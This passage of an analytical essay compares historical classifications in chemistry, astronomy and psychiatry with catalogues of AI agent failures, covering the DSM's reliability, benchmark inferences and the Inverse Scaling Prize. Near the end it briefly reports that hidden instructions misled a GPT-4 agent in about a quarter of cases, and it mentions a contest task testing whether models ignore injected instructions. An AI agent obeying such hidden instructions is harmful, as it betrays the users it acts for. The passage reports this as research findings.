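| Density of the chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.89 |
| Boiling point of the chloride | A little under 100°C | 86°C |

Mendeleev's periodic table is the best example of a classification that predicted new cases before anyone knew why it worked. He published his predicted figures 15 years before they were confirmed, so he could not have fitted them to the result. Chemists already knew from making compounds what each element combined with and in what proportions, but they could not explain why the pattern repeated.

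Atomic weight was not the explanation. Tellurium is heavier than iodine, but its chemistry puts it one place earlier. Mendeleev followed the chemistry and assumed that someone had weighed tellurium wrongly. The weight was right. In 1913 the English physicist Henry Moseley found that the X-rays an element emits depend on its place in the table, according to the rule

√*f* = *a*(*Z* − *b*),

where *f* is the frequency of a given type of X-ray, *a* and *b* are constants, and *Z* is the atomic number, the positive charge on the atom's nucleus. Tellurium has 52 units of charge and iodine 53. Chemists replaced weight with atomic number as the ordering principle and hardly had to move anything. Quantum theory later explained the repetition by the way electrons fill an atom.

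Mendeleev did not foresee argon and the other noble gases, which needed a new column in his table. He later predicted two elements lighter than hydrogen that do not exist.

### Sorting stars by their spectra

When astronomers spread starlight into its colours, they see dark lines where atoms in the star have absorbed particular wavelengths. At Harvard College Observatory, Williamina Fleming sorted more than 10,000 stars for a catalogue published in 1890, using letters that largely followed the strength of the hydrogen lines. In 1901 Annie Jump Cannon dropped most of the letters and rearranged the rest as O, B, A, F, G, K, M, because in that order all the lines, not just hydrogen's, changed gradually from one class to the next. She later classified about 225,000 stars for a catalogue the observatory published between 1918 and 1924.

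The classes were useful long before anyone could explain them fully. Around 1911, Ejnar Hertzsprung and Henry Norris Russell plotted stars' colours or classes against their brightness and found that most stars lie along a single band, with a separate group of very bright giants. Astronomers already suspected that the order of the classes followed temperature, since the stars ran from blue to red and hot objects glow bluer than cool ones. They could also identify elements from their spectral lines, because chemists had produced the same lines in the laboratory.

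In 1920 the Indian physicist Meghnad Saha worked out how heat strips electrons from atoms. In simplified form, for one element,

*n*₊*n*ₑ / *n*₀ ∝ *T*^(3/2) e^(−*χ*/*kT*),

where *n*₊ and *n*₀ are the numbers of atoms per unit volume that have and have not lost an electron, *n*ₑ is the number of free electrons, *T* is temperature, *χ* is the energy needed to remove an electron, and *k* is a constant. This explained why hydrogen lines are strongest in the middle of Cannon's order. In hotter stars, most hydrogen atoms have lost their electron and cannot absorb the light. In cooler ones, too few atoms have enough energy to absorb it at visible wavelengths. Cecilia Payne used Saha's theory in 1925 to give the classes temperatures, and showed that stars with very different spectra can be made of much the same material.

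Many astronomers once thought that stars cool from one end of Cannon's sequence to the other as they age, and astronomers still call the hot stars "early" and the cool ones "late". That causal theory failed, but Cannon's order remained in use. Nobody had to redefine the classes, because they were only letters.

Cannon's scheme was simpler than her colleague Antonia Maury's, but it left out useful information. Maury had also recorded how sharp the spectral lines were, and in 1905 Hertzsprung used her published distinction to show that her sharp-lined stars were far brighter than others of the same colour.

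### What the successes shared

Successful classifications in these cases tended to involve objects that stayed the same while people studied them, many properties that varied together, and some existing evidence about causes.

| What people classified | Were the objects stable? | What varied together? | Causal evidence at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases by symptom, 1731–1798 | Unclear | Few constant symptoms | Mostly wrong theories | Clearer definitions, little help with treatment |
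| Typhus and typhoid, 1837–1851 | Yes | Rash, lesions, course, contagion | Spread within households | Two diseases with separate sources |
| AIDS, 1981–1983 | Yes | Rare infections, weak immunity, types of exposure | Routes of transmission | Early prevention |
| Lemon and lime juice, about 1795–1900 | No | Sourness and a shared name | Good for lemons, none for limes | Loss of a remedy |
| Plants by many features, before 1859 | Yes | Most structures | Inheritance through seed | Many lasting groups |
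| Elements, 1869–1886 | Yes | Weight, density, compounds | Chemical reactions | Accurate predictions |
| Stars, 1890–1924 | Yes | Lines, colour, later brightness | Laboratory spectra | Lasting classes |

The successes had all three, so they do not show which one mattered most. Botany comes closest to isolating one of them. Linnaeus and Adanson studied the same kinds of plants and knew roughly the same amount about causes, but Linnaeus relied mainly on one set of organs and Adanson on many. Adanson's method was better at finding groups that later evidence supported. This supports checking whether several independent properties agree before trusting a category. Jenner made the same kind of check when he looked at patients' addresses after studying autopsies.

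Scurvy shows that good causal evidence is not enough. The navy had a trial and decades of success at sea, which is more than Gerhard had. But it knew only that a particular juice worked, not how much the juice could change before it stopped working. CDC's 1983 advice was specific about exposure, though it was vague about the agent. CDC also kept counting cases, whereas the navy's success had left few cases of scurvy that could reveal a bad batch of juice.

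AI failures meet the three conditions unevenly. Traces contain plenty of properties to compare, and evaluators can experiment on a model far more easily than an astronomer can on a star. Stability is the weak point, because developers often replace models. If they keep the product's name, as the navy kept the name "lime juice", users may not realise that an old fix no longer works.

### Why these episodes prove less than they seem to

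Seven well-known cases cannot give a success rate, because historians remember classifications that worked and nobody knows how many others were forgotten. *Typhus and Typhoid Fevers*, for example, rejected Gerhard's distinction and used its own, between "koino-miasmatic" and "idio-miasmatic" fevers, which doctors have forgotten. The failures are also easier to diagnose in retrospect. Anyone who knows about vitamin C can see that juice was the wrong category, but in 1900 experiments supported the theory that tainted meat caused scurvy.

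Hindsight affects how we judge the successes too. We are sure that Gerhard was right because microbiologists later found two different bacteria. In 1841, his critics had autopsies too, and a doctor who read both sides could reasonably have waited for more evidence. Hindsight also makes the three conditions easier to judge, since it is easier to see that an object was stable, or that its properties varied together, once someone has explained it. We also cannot know how Saha and Moseley would have fared without a catalogue of stars or a periodic table, so the cases do not show how much sooner the classifications brought the explanations.

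Mendeleev's published predictions suffer least from these problems, because chemists could count both his hits and his misses without knowing about atomic number. Jenner's comparison of households is nearly as good, since the expected number of mixed houses can be calculated from the hospital's own admissions. In both cases, a test available at the time could have shown that the classification was wrong, even though the cause was unknown.

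## What symptom-based psychiatric diagnosis has produced since 1980

American psychiatrists have used a deliberately descriptive classification since 1980, so it can now be judged on a long record. DSM-III was not expected to last. *Alternative futures for the DSM revision process* quotes the manual's introduction, which called it "only one still frame" in a continuing attempt to understand mental disorders.

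### From judgement to checklists

The previous manual, DSM-II, defined depressive neurosis as "an excessive reaction of depression" due to an internal conflict or to an event such as the loss of a cherished possession. Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, ask whether depression after losing a favourite cat would be excessive. Psychiatrists would disagree. The definition also let doctors attribute depression to an internal conflict, which nobody could observe.

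By the 1970s this vagueness was damaging the profession. Psychiatrists in New York and London were diagnosing schizophrenia at very different rates. In 1973 the journal *Science* published a report that hospitals had admitted healthy people who pretended to hear voices, and that doctors had diagnosed nearly all of them with schizophrenia. (The journalist Susannah Cahalan later found evidence that its author had misreported parts of the study.)

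DSM-III replaced such judgements with checklists. A diagnosis of major depression now requires at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The threshold of five did not come from data. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, as saying that four "seemed like not enough" and six seemed like too much.

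Spitzer took the method from a group at Washington University in St. Louis. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes how this group wrote explicit criteria for about a dozen conditions. When a patient fitted none of them, which happened in up to a third of cases, the group recorded the illness as undiagnosed. Spitzer's team extended the checklists to far more disorders.

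### The Robins and Guze programme

The St. Louis group wanted diagnoses to be valid as well as agreed on, and in 1970 two of its members, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, set out a way to check validity. Researchers would describe a syndrome and write rules to separate it from other disorders. They would then look for evidence beyond the symptoms by running laboratory tests, following patients over time and finding out whether relatives had the same illness. They could revise the description after a result at any stage. Each revision was supposed to produce a group of patients who were more alike in their symptoms, their outcomes and eventually the cause of their illness.

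Robins and Guze tried the method on schizophrenia. From follow-up and family studies, they concluded that patients with a good prognosis had a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. Like Gerhard and Jenner, who had separated typhus from typhoid, they divided a category without knowing the cause of either part.

However, according to *The DSM validation method and its decision points* (Rodríguez Puente, 2026), the editors of DSM-III and later editions never applied Robins and Guze's method systematically. The American Psychiatric Association did eventually adopt a version of Kendler's list of validators for people proposing changes to DSM-5. The history since 1980 has therefore tested symptom checklists thoroughly but Robins and Guze's method only partially.

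### Agreement between psychiatrists

Psychiatrists tested DSM-III in field trials before its publication, and the manual's appendix reported how well pairs of clinicians agreed. Darrel Regier and colleagues published the equivalent results for DSM-5 in 2013.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, DSM-III (second phase) | Kappa, DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Major depression | 0.80 | 0.28 |
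| Anxiety | 0.72 | 0.20 |

To see what these numbers mean for a patient, suppose that each of two clinicians diagnoses depression in a share *p* of patients. If one of them has made the diagnosis, the probability that the other also makes it is

*p* + κ(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 20 per cent, the second clinician confirms 84 per cent of the first one's diagnoses at a kappa of 0.80, but only 42 per cent at a kappa of 0.28.

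The trials had changed, so the lower agreement does not show that the criteria had got worse. Those for depression had hardly changed. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians volunteered and usually worked with a colleague, and some pairs sat in on the same interview, so both heard the same answers. In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, and neither knew the other's diagnosis. The DSM-III figures are also for broad classes, so two clinicians who diagnosed different anxiety disorders in the same patient counted as agreeing, whereas the DSM-5 figure is for generalized anxiety disorder alone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dueling Diagnoses* reports that agreement generally fell as the tests of it improved.

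Some diagnoses did well even under the stricter design, including post-traumatic stress disorder, with a kappa of 0.67. Researchers can also do better than ordinary clinicians by using structured interviews, which give every patient the same questions. Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky, in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003), credit explicit definitions with a dramatic improvement in reliability, at least in research that used such interviews. Written criteria therefore made high agreement possible but did not produce it on their own. The annotators of AI traces who reached a kappa of 0.88 on MAST had worked together on the definitions, so their test was closer to the DSM-III design than to the DSM-5 one.

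### What a diagnosis predicts

The broadest diagnoses help with prediction. Surís and colleagues point out that schizophrenia, mood disorders and substance use disorders have different prognoses and need different treatments. Finer predictions are harder. A 2021 study by Monika Waszczuk and colleagues followed adolescents, primary care patients who had experienced trauma, and psychiatric patients. According to the Association for Psychological Science, personality traits predicted better than past diagnoses who would develop a disorder, whose symptoms would persist and who would have trouble functioning.

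The manual's editors have also removed a distinction that seemed to improve prediction. The psychiatrist Paula Clayton found that many recently bereaved people met the criteria for depression, though she assumed that they were grieving normally. DSM-III therefore excluded most such cases from the diagnosis of major depression. *Klerman's “credo” reconsidered* (Wakefield, 2022) cites later surveys in which people covered by this exclusion had much better outcomes than others with depressive symptoms. DSM-5 dropped the exclusion after Kendler and others argued that depression following a death did not differ clinically from other depression, and that it made no sense to exempt bereavement but not divorce or job loss.

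The exclusion required doctors to consider what had set off the symptoms, so it brought a little causal information into a descriptive manual. Extending it to other losses would have answered the criticism that it was inconsistent, but doctors would then have had to judge which losses were severe enough. Nesse and Stein think that removing the exclusion would make diagnoses more consistent but less valid.

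### What a diagnosis does for treatment

Shared criteria let researchers at many hospitals recruit similar patients, pool their results and write treatment guidelines. Wakefield, writing in World Psychiatry (2022), counts this as a major benefit of DSM-III because findings from rival approaches could accumulate. He also says that the gains in treatment and in knowledge of causes have been much smaller than one might wish.

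One reason may be that a single diagnosis covers patients who need different treatments. Researchers have begun to find signs of this in depression. Psychiatry at the Margins describes two candidate subtypes from the American Psychiatric Association's review of biological research. About 27 per cent of patients have raised levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation in the blood, and respond better to certain other antidepressants than to SSRIs, the most common kind. Another group, about 25 per cent, have reduced activity in brain regions used for cognitive control. SSRIs do not work well for them, but cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation of the brain may.

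If these findings hold up, "major depression" is much like the label "hallucination" in the earlier invented example, which covered errors that needed different fixes. But the research also depended on the label, because researchers had to assemble a group of depressed patients before they could discover that a quarter of them differ from the rest.

### How varied one diagnosis can be

The rule of five symptoms out of nine shows how much variety a checklist allows. The number of ways to have at least five is

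C(9,5) + C(9,6) + C(9,7) + C(9,8) + C(9,9) = 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Some of these combinations include neither low mood nor loss of interest. Patients with those combinations would need at least five of the other seven symptoms, which can happen in

C(7,5) + C(7,6) + C(7,7) = 21 + 7 + 1 = 29

ways. That leaves 227 combinations that qualify as major depression.

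Two people who each meet five of the nine criteria for major depression must share at least one, since 5 + 5 − 9 = 1. But Nesse and Stein are right that they may share no specific symptom. One patient might have low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another might have lost interest in everything, sleep all day, feel worthless, be unable to concentrate and think about suicide. The only criterion they share is disturbed sleep, and one sleeps too little while the other sleeps too much.

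For PTSD, 636,120 combinations of symptoms qualify for the diagnosis. Wakefield shows that such figures do not discredit the manual, though critics often quote them as if they did. He found a list of 16 possible symptoms of COVID-19. If any two or more are enough to suspect the disease, 2¹⁶ − 16 − 1 = 65,519 combinations qualify, yet one virus causes them all. Researchers have to investigate whether a varied group has a common cause, because counting combinations cannot show it.

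Doctors can test for the virus, but they have no such test for depression, so they cannot show that the 227 combinations belong together or that the right nine symptoms are on the list. In 2016 Eiko Fried and colleagues analysed 28 symptoms in 3,463 depressed patients. They found that symptoms missing from the DSM's list, such as irritability and anxiety, were as closely connected with the rest as those on it.

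### More categories and more overlap

By one widely used count, the DSM contained 106 diagnoses in 1952, 182 in 1968, 265 in 1980, 292 in 1987 and 297 in 1994. More recent numbers depend heavily on what one counts. Saxe and colleagues found 157 disorders in DSM-5, while *Radical changes could be coming to 'psychiatry's bible'* (Christensen, 2026) gives more than 300 for the 2022 revision of DSM-5, which changed the list very little.

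These figures fit badly with the argument that categories multiply because no theory connects them. The number of categories grew fastest, by 72 per cent, between the first two editions, when psychoanalytic theory still shaped the manual. DSM-III added 46 per cent, and the list grew by only 12 per cent over the next 14 years. But no general consolidation followed, although Robins and Guze's method should have led to merging any two syndromes that turned out to have the same course, family pattern and biology.

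Some diagnoses have merged, as when DSM-5 combined substance abuse and substance dependence into a single disorder. Its editors saw no natural line between having this disorder and not having it, so they set a threshold that would cover about as many people as the two old diagnoses combined. Critics objected that a threshold this low would include people who were not ill. The editors replied that they had weighed this against the need to identify everyone who might benefit from treatment. The merger shortened the list of diagnoses without explaining anything new about the disorder.

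Most people who qualify for one diagnosis also qualify for another. Part of this overlap came from the 1987 revision of DSM-III, which removed a ranking of disorders under which some diagnoses ruled out others. Recorded overlap then rose sharply. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, has said that many people receive five diagnoses when they have only one underlying condition. That may be true of some patients, but overlap alone does not prove it. Wakefield notes that about 77 per cent of older people have two or more chronic physical diseases, yet doctors still regard arthritis and diabetes as separate diseases. Kendell and Jablensky instead looked for gaps between disorders, where few patients have a mixture of symptoms, and found little evidence of such gaps.

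### General paresis

Psychiatrists who hoped that good descriptions would lead to causes had a famous precedent in general paresis, also called general paralysis of the insane. In 1822 the French physician Antoine Bayle argued that certain patients with grandiose delusions and worsening paralysis had a single disease, because he found inflamed membranes around their brains after death. The disease had a recognisable course, usually ending in death within a few years, and physical signs such as slurred speech and pupils that did not react to light.

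Some doctors suspected from the 1850s that syphilis caused paresis. In 1897 Richard von Krafft-Ebing reported an experiment in which nine patients with paresis received injections of material from syphilitic sores. None developed syphilis, which suggested that they already had it. In 1913 Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in patients' brains. Julius Wagner-Jauregg began treating paresis in 1917 by giving patients malaria, and the fever helped some of them. From the 1940s doctors could cure the infection with penicillin.

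Once doctors knew the cause, they could explain paresis, various sores and rashes, and a wasting disease of the spinal cord as effects of one infection, syphilis. No classification by symptoms would have grouped these together. Knowing the cause helped less with prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out in 1959 that syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but only a small minority of people with untreated syphilis develop it, so a doctor who knows that someone has syphilis should still predict that they will not get paresis.

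The example of paresis led psychiatrists to expect one cause for each syndrome, which may have been a mistake. Paresis had physical signs, a typical course and visible brain damage. Apart from neurological conditions such as Alzheimer's and Huntington's disease, no major disorder in the manual has an abnormality that could serve as a test for it. Nesse and Stein argue that many syndromes elsewhere in medicine also have several causes and blurred boundaries. Heart failure, for instance, can follow a heart attack, years of high blood pressure or a faulty valve. Doctors treat it successfully without defining it by a single cause, but they have a good understanding of what the heart is for and how it works.

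### Starting from biology

In 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared, the National Institute of Mental Health announced that it would move its research away from the manual's categories. Its director, Thomas Insel, argued that symptoms alone rarely indicate the best treatment. The institute's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), starts from systems that everyone has, such as those for responding to threats and rewards, thinking, and regulating sleep. Researchers can study each system at several levels, from genes and cells to behaviour and self-reports. They might recruit anyone whose amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, reacts strongly to threats, instead of comparing people with and without an anxiety disorder.

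RDoC is a research framework and was never meant for diagnosing patients in its present form. The most developed result of this general approach is probably the work on psychosis, in which a research consortium used brain recordings, scans, eye movements and cognitive tests to sort patients into three "biotypes" that cut across schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Patients with low levels of one kind of electrical brain activity may respond better to the drug clozapine, but this needs confirmation.

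None of this has yet changed routine diagnosis. In 2026 the American Psychiatric Association's subcommittee on biology concluded that, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease, no biological marker was accurate enough for everyday use. Genetic scores, for example, are still far from accurate enough. People in the top tenth for genetic risk of schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. If the usual risk is 1 per cent, theirs is about 2.3 per cent, so nearly 98 per cent of them would not have it. Insel said in 2017 that the institute had spent perhaps $20 billion during his 13 years there, and that he did not think this had reduced suicides or hospital stays.

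### Replacing categories with dimensions

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) keeps to symptoms but gives up the checklists. Its developers collect data on many symptoms from large numbers of people and look for groups of symptoms that rise and fall together. In the simplest version of this method, each symptom depends partly on an unobserved factor *F*:

*xᵢ* = *λᵢF* + *eᵢ*,

where *λᵢ* is the strength of the connection and *eᵢ* is whatever else affects that symptom. If all the variables are on a standard scale and the *e* terms are unrelated, the correlation between two symptoms is simply *λᵢλⱼ*. Ten symptoms have 45 correlations between them, and a single factor can summarise all 45 with ten numbers if the model fits.

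HiTOP arranges such factors in levels. Symptoms and traits form the lowest level. Narrow factors come next, such as distress, which covers much of depression, generalized anxiety and PTSD. Six broad spectra are above those, including internalizing, which contains distress. A general factor for all mental illness is at the top. A patient has a position on each dimension instead of a set of separate diagnoses.

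This is consolidation of a kind, and Psychiatry at the Margins reports that at the level of the spectra, HiTOP's dimensions are more stable than DSM categories and more strongly related to validators. But a factor that summarises correlations need not be a cause. Insomnia and fatigue would also be correlated if sleeping badly made people tired and there were no common factor. Researchers who study disorders as networks of symptoms take this possibility seriously. Richard McNally and colleagues found that poor sleep was central to the PTSD symptoms of survivors of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and suggested that improving sleep might relieve the other symptoms. HiTOP and a network model may fit the same survey almost equally well, so only a treatment trial can show whether improving sleep has this effect.

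Wakefield objects that HiTOP only renames the problem of overlap. A patient with severe anxiety and severe depression has one position on the dimensions instead of two diagnoses, but it is still unclear why the two occur together. He also argues that being at the extreme of a dimension does not make someone ill, any more than being unusually tall does, so doctors would still need a reason to say that something had gone wrong. Many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to prescribe a drug or whether an insurer should pay for it, so someone would still have to set cutoffs on the dimensions.

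### Was the programme ever carried out?

Klerman had defended classifying disorders by their symptoms as a strategy for a period when causes were unknown, and that period has now lasted more than four decades. In *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM* (2016), Tsou blames the strategy itself for the delay. He argues that researchers came to treat the DSM's categories as fixed and studied the disorders as defined, without testing the definitions, and that funding agencies and regulators reinforced this by requiring DSM diagnoses. Tsou would tie the criteria for each disorder to biological mechanisms, and thinks enough is known to begin with schizophrenia and depression.

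His evidence for depression is mainly that drugs that increase the activity of serotonin and similar brain chemicals relieve it, while some drugs with the opposite effect can bring it on. These are interventions, so they are stronger evidence of a cause than correlations are. But a treatment can work without reversing the original cause. Aspirin, for example, relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A manual that defined depression by low serotonin in 2016 would have made an unproven cause part of the diagnosis, which DSM-III was written to avoid.

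Wakefield defends the descriptive programme by questioning whether psychiatry ever carried it out properly. Robins and Guze wanted narrow groups of patients who clearly had something wrong with them. But Spitzer made the same criteria serve both researchers and clinicians, and clinicians had good reasons to want them broad. Missing a patient who needs help often seems worse than treating one who does not, and in the United States many patients need a diagnosis before insurance will pay. If broad criteria let many people going through ordinary grief or a divorce into a study of depression, it will be harder to find whatever distinguishes the people with a disorder.

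Such a defence could excuse any failure, since someone can always say that a method should have been applied more strictly. But researchers could test Wakefield's version by removing the probable false positives from an existing study of depression and checking whether the remaining patients were more alike in their outcomes, families or biology. The bereavement surveys did part of this, and their results supported him on outcomes.

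The disappointing results of biological research also support his case. If symptom-based categories had been the main obstacle, researchers who abandoned them should have made faster progress, but after more than a decade they have found some promising subtypes and no new diagnosis. Progress may instead be slow because the brain is hard to understand and mental disorders have many small causes that combine differently in different people. That would explain why research using the descriptive manual has not found causes, but it would not show that using the manual was the best way to look for them.

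### Plans for the next manual

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published its ideas for the next edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* proposes an assessment with four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur across many disorders. A doctor who knows little about a patient could record a broad category such as psychosis and make the diagnosis more specific later. The association also wants to replace "Statistical" in the manual's name with "Scientific".

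According to KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026), committee chair Maria Oquendo said that perhaps the most salient criticism of the manual was that it does not address causes. The committee now wants to acknowledge that biology, experience and environment interact to produce mental disorders, though it accepts that scientists do not yet understand how. In its example, the record of a patient with prolonged grief, PTSD and alcohol use disorder would also include a low income, childhood abuse and an overactive amygdala. Listing these facts could help a doctor plan treatment but would not show which of them caused which disorder. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) argues more broadly that new sections on biology and circumstances leave open whether the diagnoses themselves are valid.

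The next manual would also be online, so its editors could update it continually instead of about every 15 years. Corrections would reach doctors sooner, and editors could add a validated blood test for a subtype of depression without waiting for a new edition. But researchers have been able to pool decades of trials partly because the criteria for depression barely changed. If the definitions start changing every year or two, clinicians will need to rediagnose a fixed set of recorded interviews under each version, just as evaluators would need to relabel old traces.

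## Whether failure categories predict the behaviour of new models

AI evaluators compile a failure catalogue from particular models doing particular tasks, and then want to use it for other models and tasks. They can't assume that next year's models will behave like this year's, whereas a psychiatrist studying depression can expect next year's patients to be much the same.

In one test, a language model applied MAST's categories to two systems that MAST's developers had not studied, and its labels largely agreed with those of human experts. But the test involved labelling failures after they happened, and did not require anyone to forecast how often each failure would occur.

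### Why two sound studies may not add up

One study might show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers catch most of the errors in AI drafts. It is tempting to conclude that the model and a lawyer together will produce reliable work. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that good evidence for each step does not by itself support the two steps joined together:

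Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Here C₁ and C₂ are the two inferences, Warr means there is enough evidence for an inference, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference from the start of C₁ to the end of C₂.

Sometimes the end of one step doesn't match the start of the next. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in drafts from a tool that searches for its own texts. Both results could be true while a fifth of the finished memos omit a decisive case, because neither study measured omissions. To expose such gaps, Reynolds proposes that evaluators record five things for the start and end of every step: the system, the cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period.

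Combining two studies can also mislead even if they match on all five. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of defective drafts on average, and an evaluator applies that figure to two systems that produced equal numbers of drafts. The numbers below are invented.

| | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a defect | 40% | 10% |
| Defective drafts that reviewers catch | 98% | 58% |
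| Predicted defects after review, using the 90% average | 4% | 1% |
| Actual defects after review | 0.8% | 4.2% |

The low-scoring system invents citations, which reviewers spot easily, while the high-scoring one mostly leaves out cases, which is harder to notice. The evaluator's prediction therefore ranks the two systems in the wrong order, although the 90 per cent average is correct. A catalogue that separated the two kinds of defect would have prevented the mistake, so evaluators have good reason to record failure modes as well as scores.

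Reynolds also works through a longer case with made-up results. Employment lawyers at an Ontario firm want an AI tool to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and on how much notice a dismissed employee should receive. The model inside the tool has a high score for legal reasoning. The firm tries the tool on 200 requests of each kind, and lawyers review every memo. The firm will approve each use only if it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of reviewed memos are defective, and if no memo cites a source that nobody can find.

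Only one of the 200 termination memos is defective after review, so that use passes, but the notice memos fail because 18 are defective and two citations don't lead to a source. When the firm adds irrelevant cases to the search results, two termination memos are defective. The true defect rate could then be as high as 3.11 per cent, so the firm can't decide whether that use passes under these conditions. It also can't decide about the next version of the model, because nobody has tested it.

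These verdicts do not depend on the benchmark score. The firm would have to test several tools, rather than one, to tell whether higher scores go with fewer defects.

Failure profiles have the same limits. An analysis using MAST linked Gemini-3-Flash's failures on IBM's IT tasks to incorrect verification. We would need more evidence to expect the same failures from the next Gemini model on those tasks, and separate evidence to expect them from Gemini-3-Flash in office work.

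### Recurrence across papers

The number of separate studies that report similar failures could be evidence that failure categories predict the behaviour of new models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agents from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks. It listed more than sixty named kinds of error and merged them into six clusters.

| Cluster | Example | Change over time |
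|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Agents invent function names or arguments | Single calls have improved steadily, long exchanges less so |
| Planning | GPT-4 produced acceptable travel plans 0.6% of the time | About 10% with a later model, 65% with outside checking software |
| Long tasks | Under 10% success on tasks that take people over four hours | The length agents can manage doubled about every seven months |
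| Coordination between agents | MAST's 14 failure modes | No trend reported |
| Safety and security | Hidden instructions misled a GPT-4 agent in about 24% of cases | Models with safety training are less vulnerable |
| Measurement validity | One coding agent's score fell from 12.5% to 4% after correction | Researchers have repaired some benchmarks |

Albayaydh and colleagues are reassured that several research teams independently arrived at overlapping categories. The overlap suggests that the categories are not one team's invention, but it is weaker evidence that the failures persist in newer models, because the review compiled published results and did not rerun old tests on new models. A 2023 paper and a 2026 paper that both report planning failures may have used different tasks and counted different things.

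Some of the overlap may be only in the wording. Albayaydh and colleagues say that MAST's groups, including its verification failures, map closely onto their clusters for coordination and measurement validity. But MAST's verification failures occur when agents check their own work badly, whereas the measurement cluster covers benchmarks that score agents wrongly. The review also merged inventing function names with making the wrong number of function calls. Both involve tools, but they might need different fixes.

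The clusters are also so broad that they are almost bound to recur. Five of them correspond roughly to things an agent has to do, such as choosing a tool, making a plan or keeping track of a long task. Almost any failure will belong to one of these, so we would learn little from finding the same five in next year's models.

Rates are more informative, and the review's figures show how quickly a category can change while its name stays the same. If the length of task that agents can manage doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years. The four-hour figure is already out of date, because by late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Long-horizon failure" may still be a useful label, but a prediction based on it has to specify how long the task is and when the model was released.

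It is better for one team to apply the same labels to many models. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) did this with about 10,000 traces from seven models on four benchmarks, and found that some failure patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families. This is good evidence that the patterns are not peculiar to one developer. However, a pattern that several existing models share may disappear in the next generation.

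### The Inverse Scaling Prize

An earlier contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, shows how this can happen. Researchers had found that language models improved steadily as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. The contest, launched in 2022, offered prizes for tasks on which larger models did *worse*. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. Nobody won the $100,000 grand prize, partly because few tasks showed that the failures would do harm in practice.

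In one winning task, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake. In another, the prompt gave ten examples of people who made bets and asked whether each bet was a good decision. In the examples, every sensible bet won and every foolish one lost. The last question described a foolish bet that happened to win. Small models guessed, while larger ones picked up the pattern in the examples and called the bet a good decision.

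Contestants developed their tasks on OpenAI's GPT-3. To avoid results that held for only one family of models, the organisers then tested the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind. Most of the winning tasks showed the same decline in most families.

But the decline often did not continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell and then rose again once models were large enough. On the tasks that still showed inverse scaling, adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat. GPT-4 did well on the betting task and was nearly perfect on another winning task, which involved simple algebra. On a task that tested whether models would ignore instructions hidden in their input, performance instead improved at first and then got worse.

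The held-out models were new to the contestants but not much more advanced than the models they already had. Testing a category on other current models therefore cannot replace testing it on later ones.

The contest also offers a small test of whether causal categories predict better. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four suspected causes: memorised text that overrides instructions, imitation of bad patterns in the training data, an easier task that distracts from the real one, and misleading examples in the prompt. These groups did not predict which trends would reverse and which would continue. Google's PaLM models, for instance, recovered strongly on a "distractor" task that involved rounding numbers but kept getting worse on another that involved choosing useful information. Because the causes were only hypotheses, this result is stronger evidence against these four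 categories than against causal categories in general.

### Predicting from abilities and demands

Another approach predicts failures from what a task requires and what a model can do, without naming types of failure. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover knowledge of broad subjects, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it involves. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has detailed descriptions up to level 5 and beyond.

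GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with a consensus of five people. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and worked out each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

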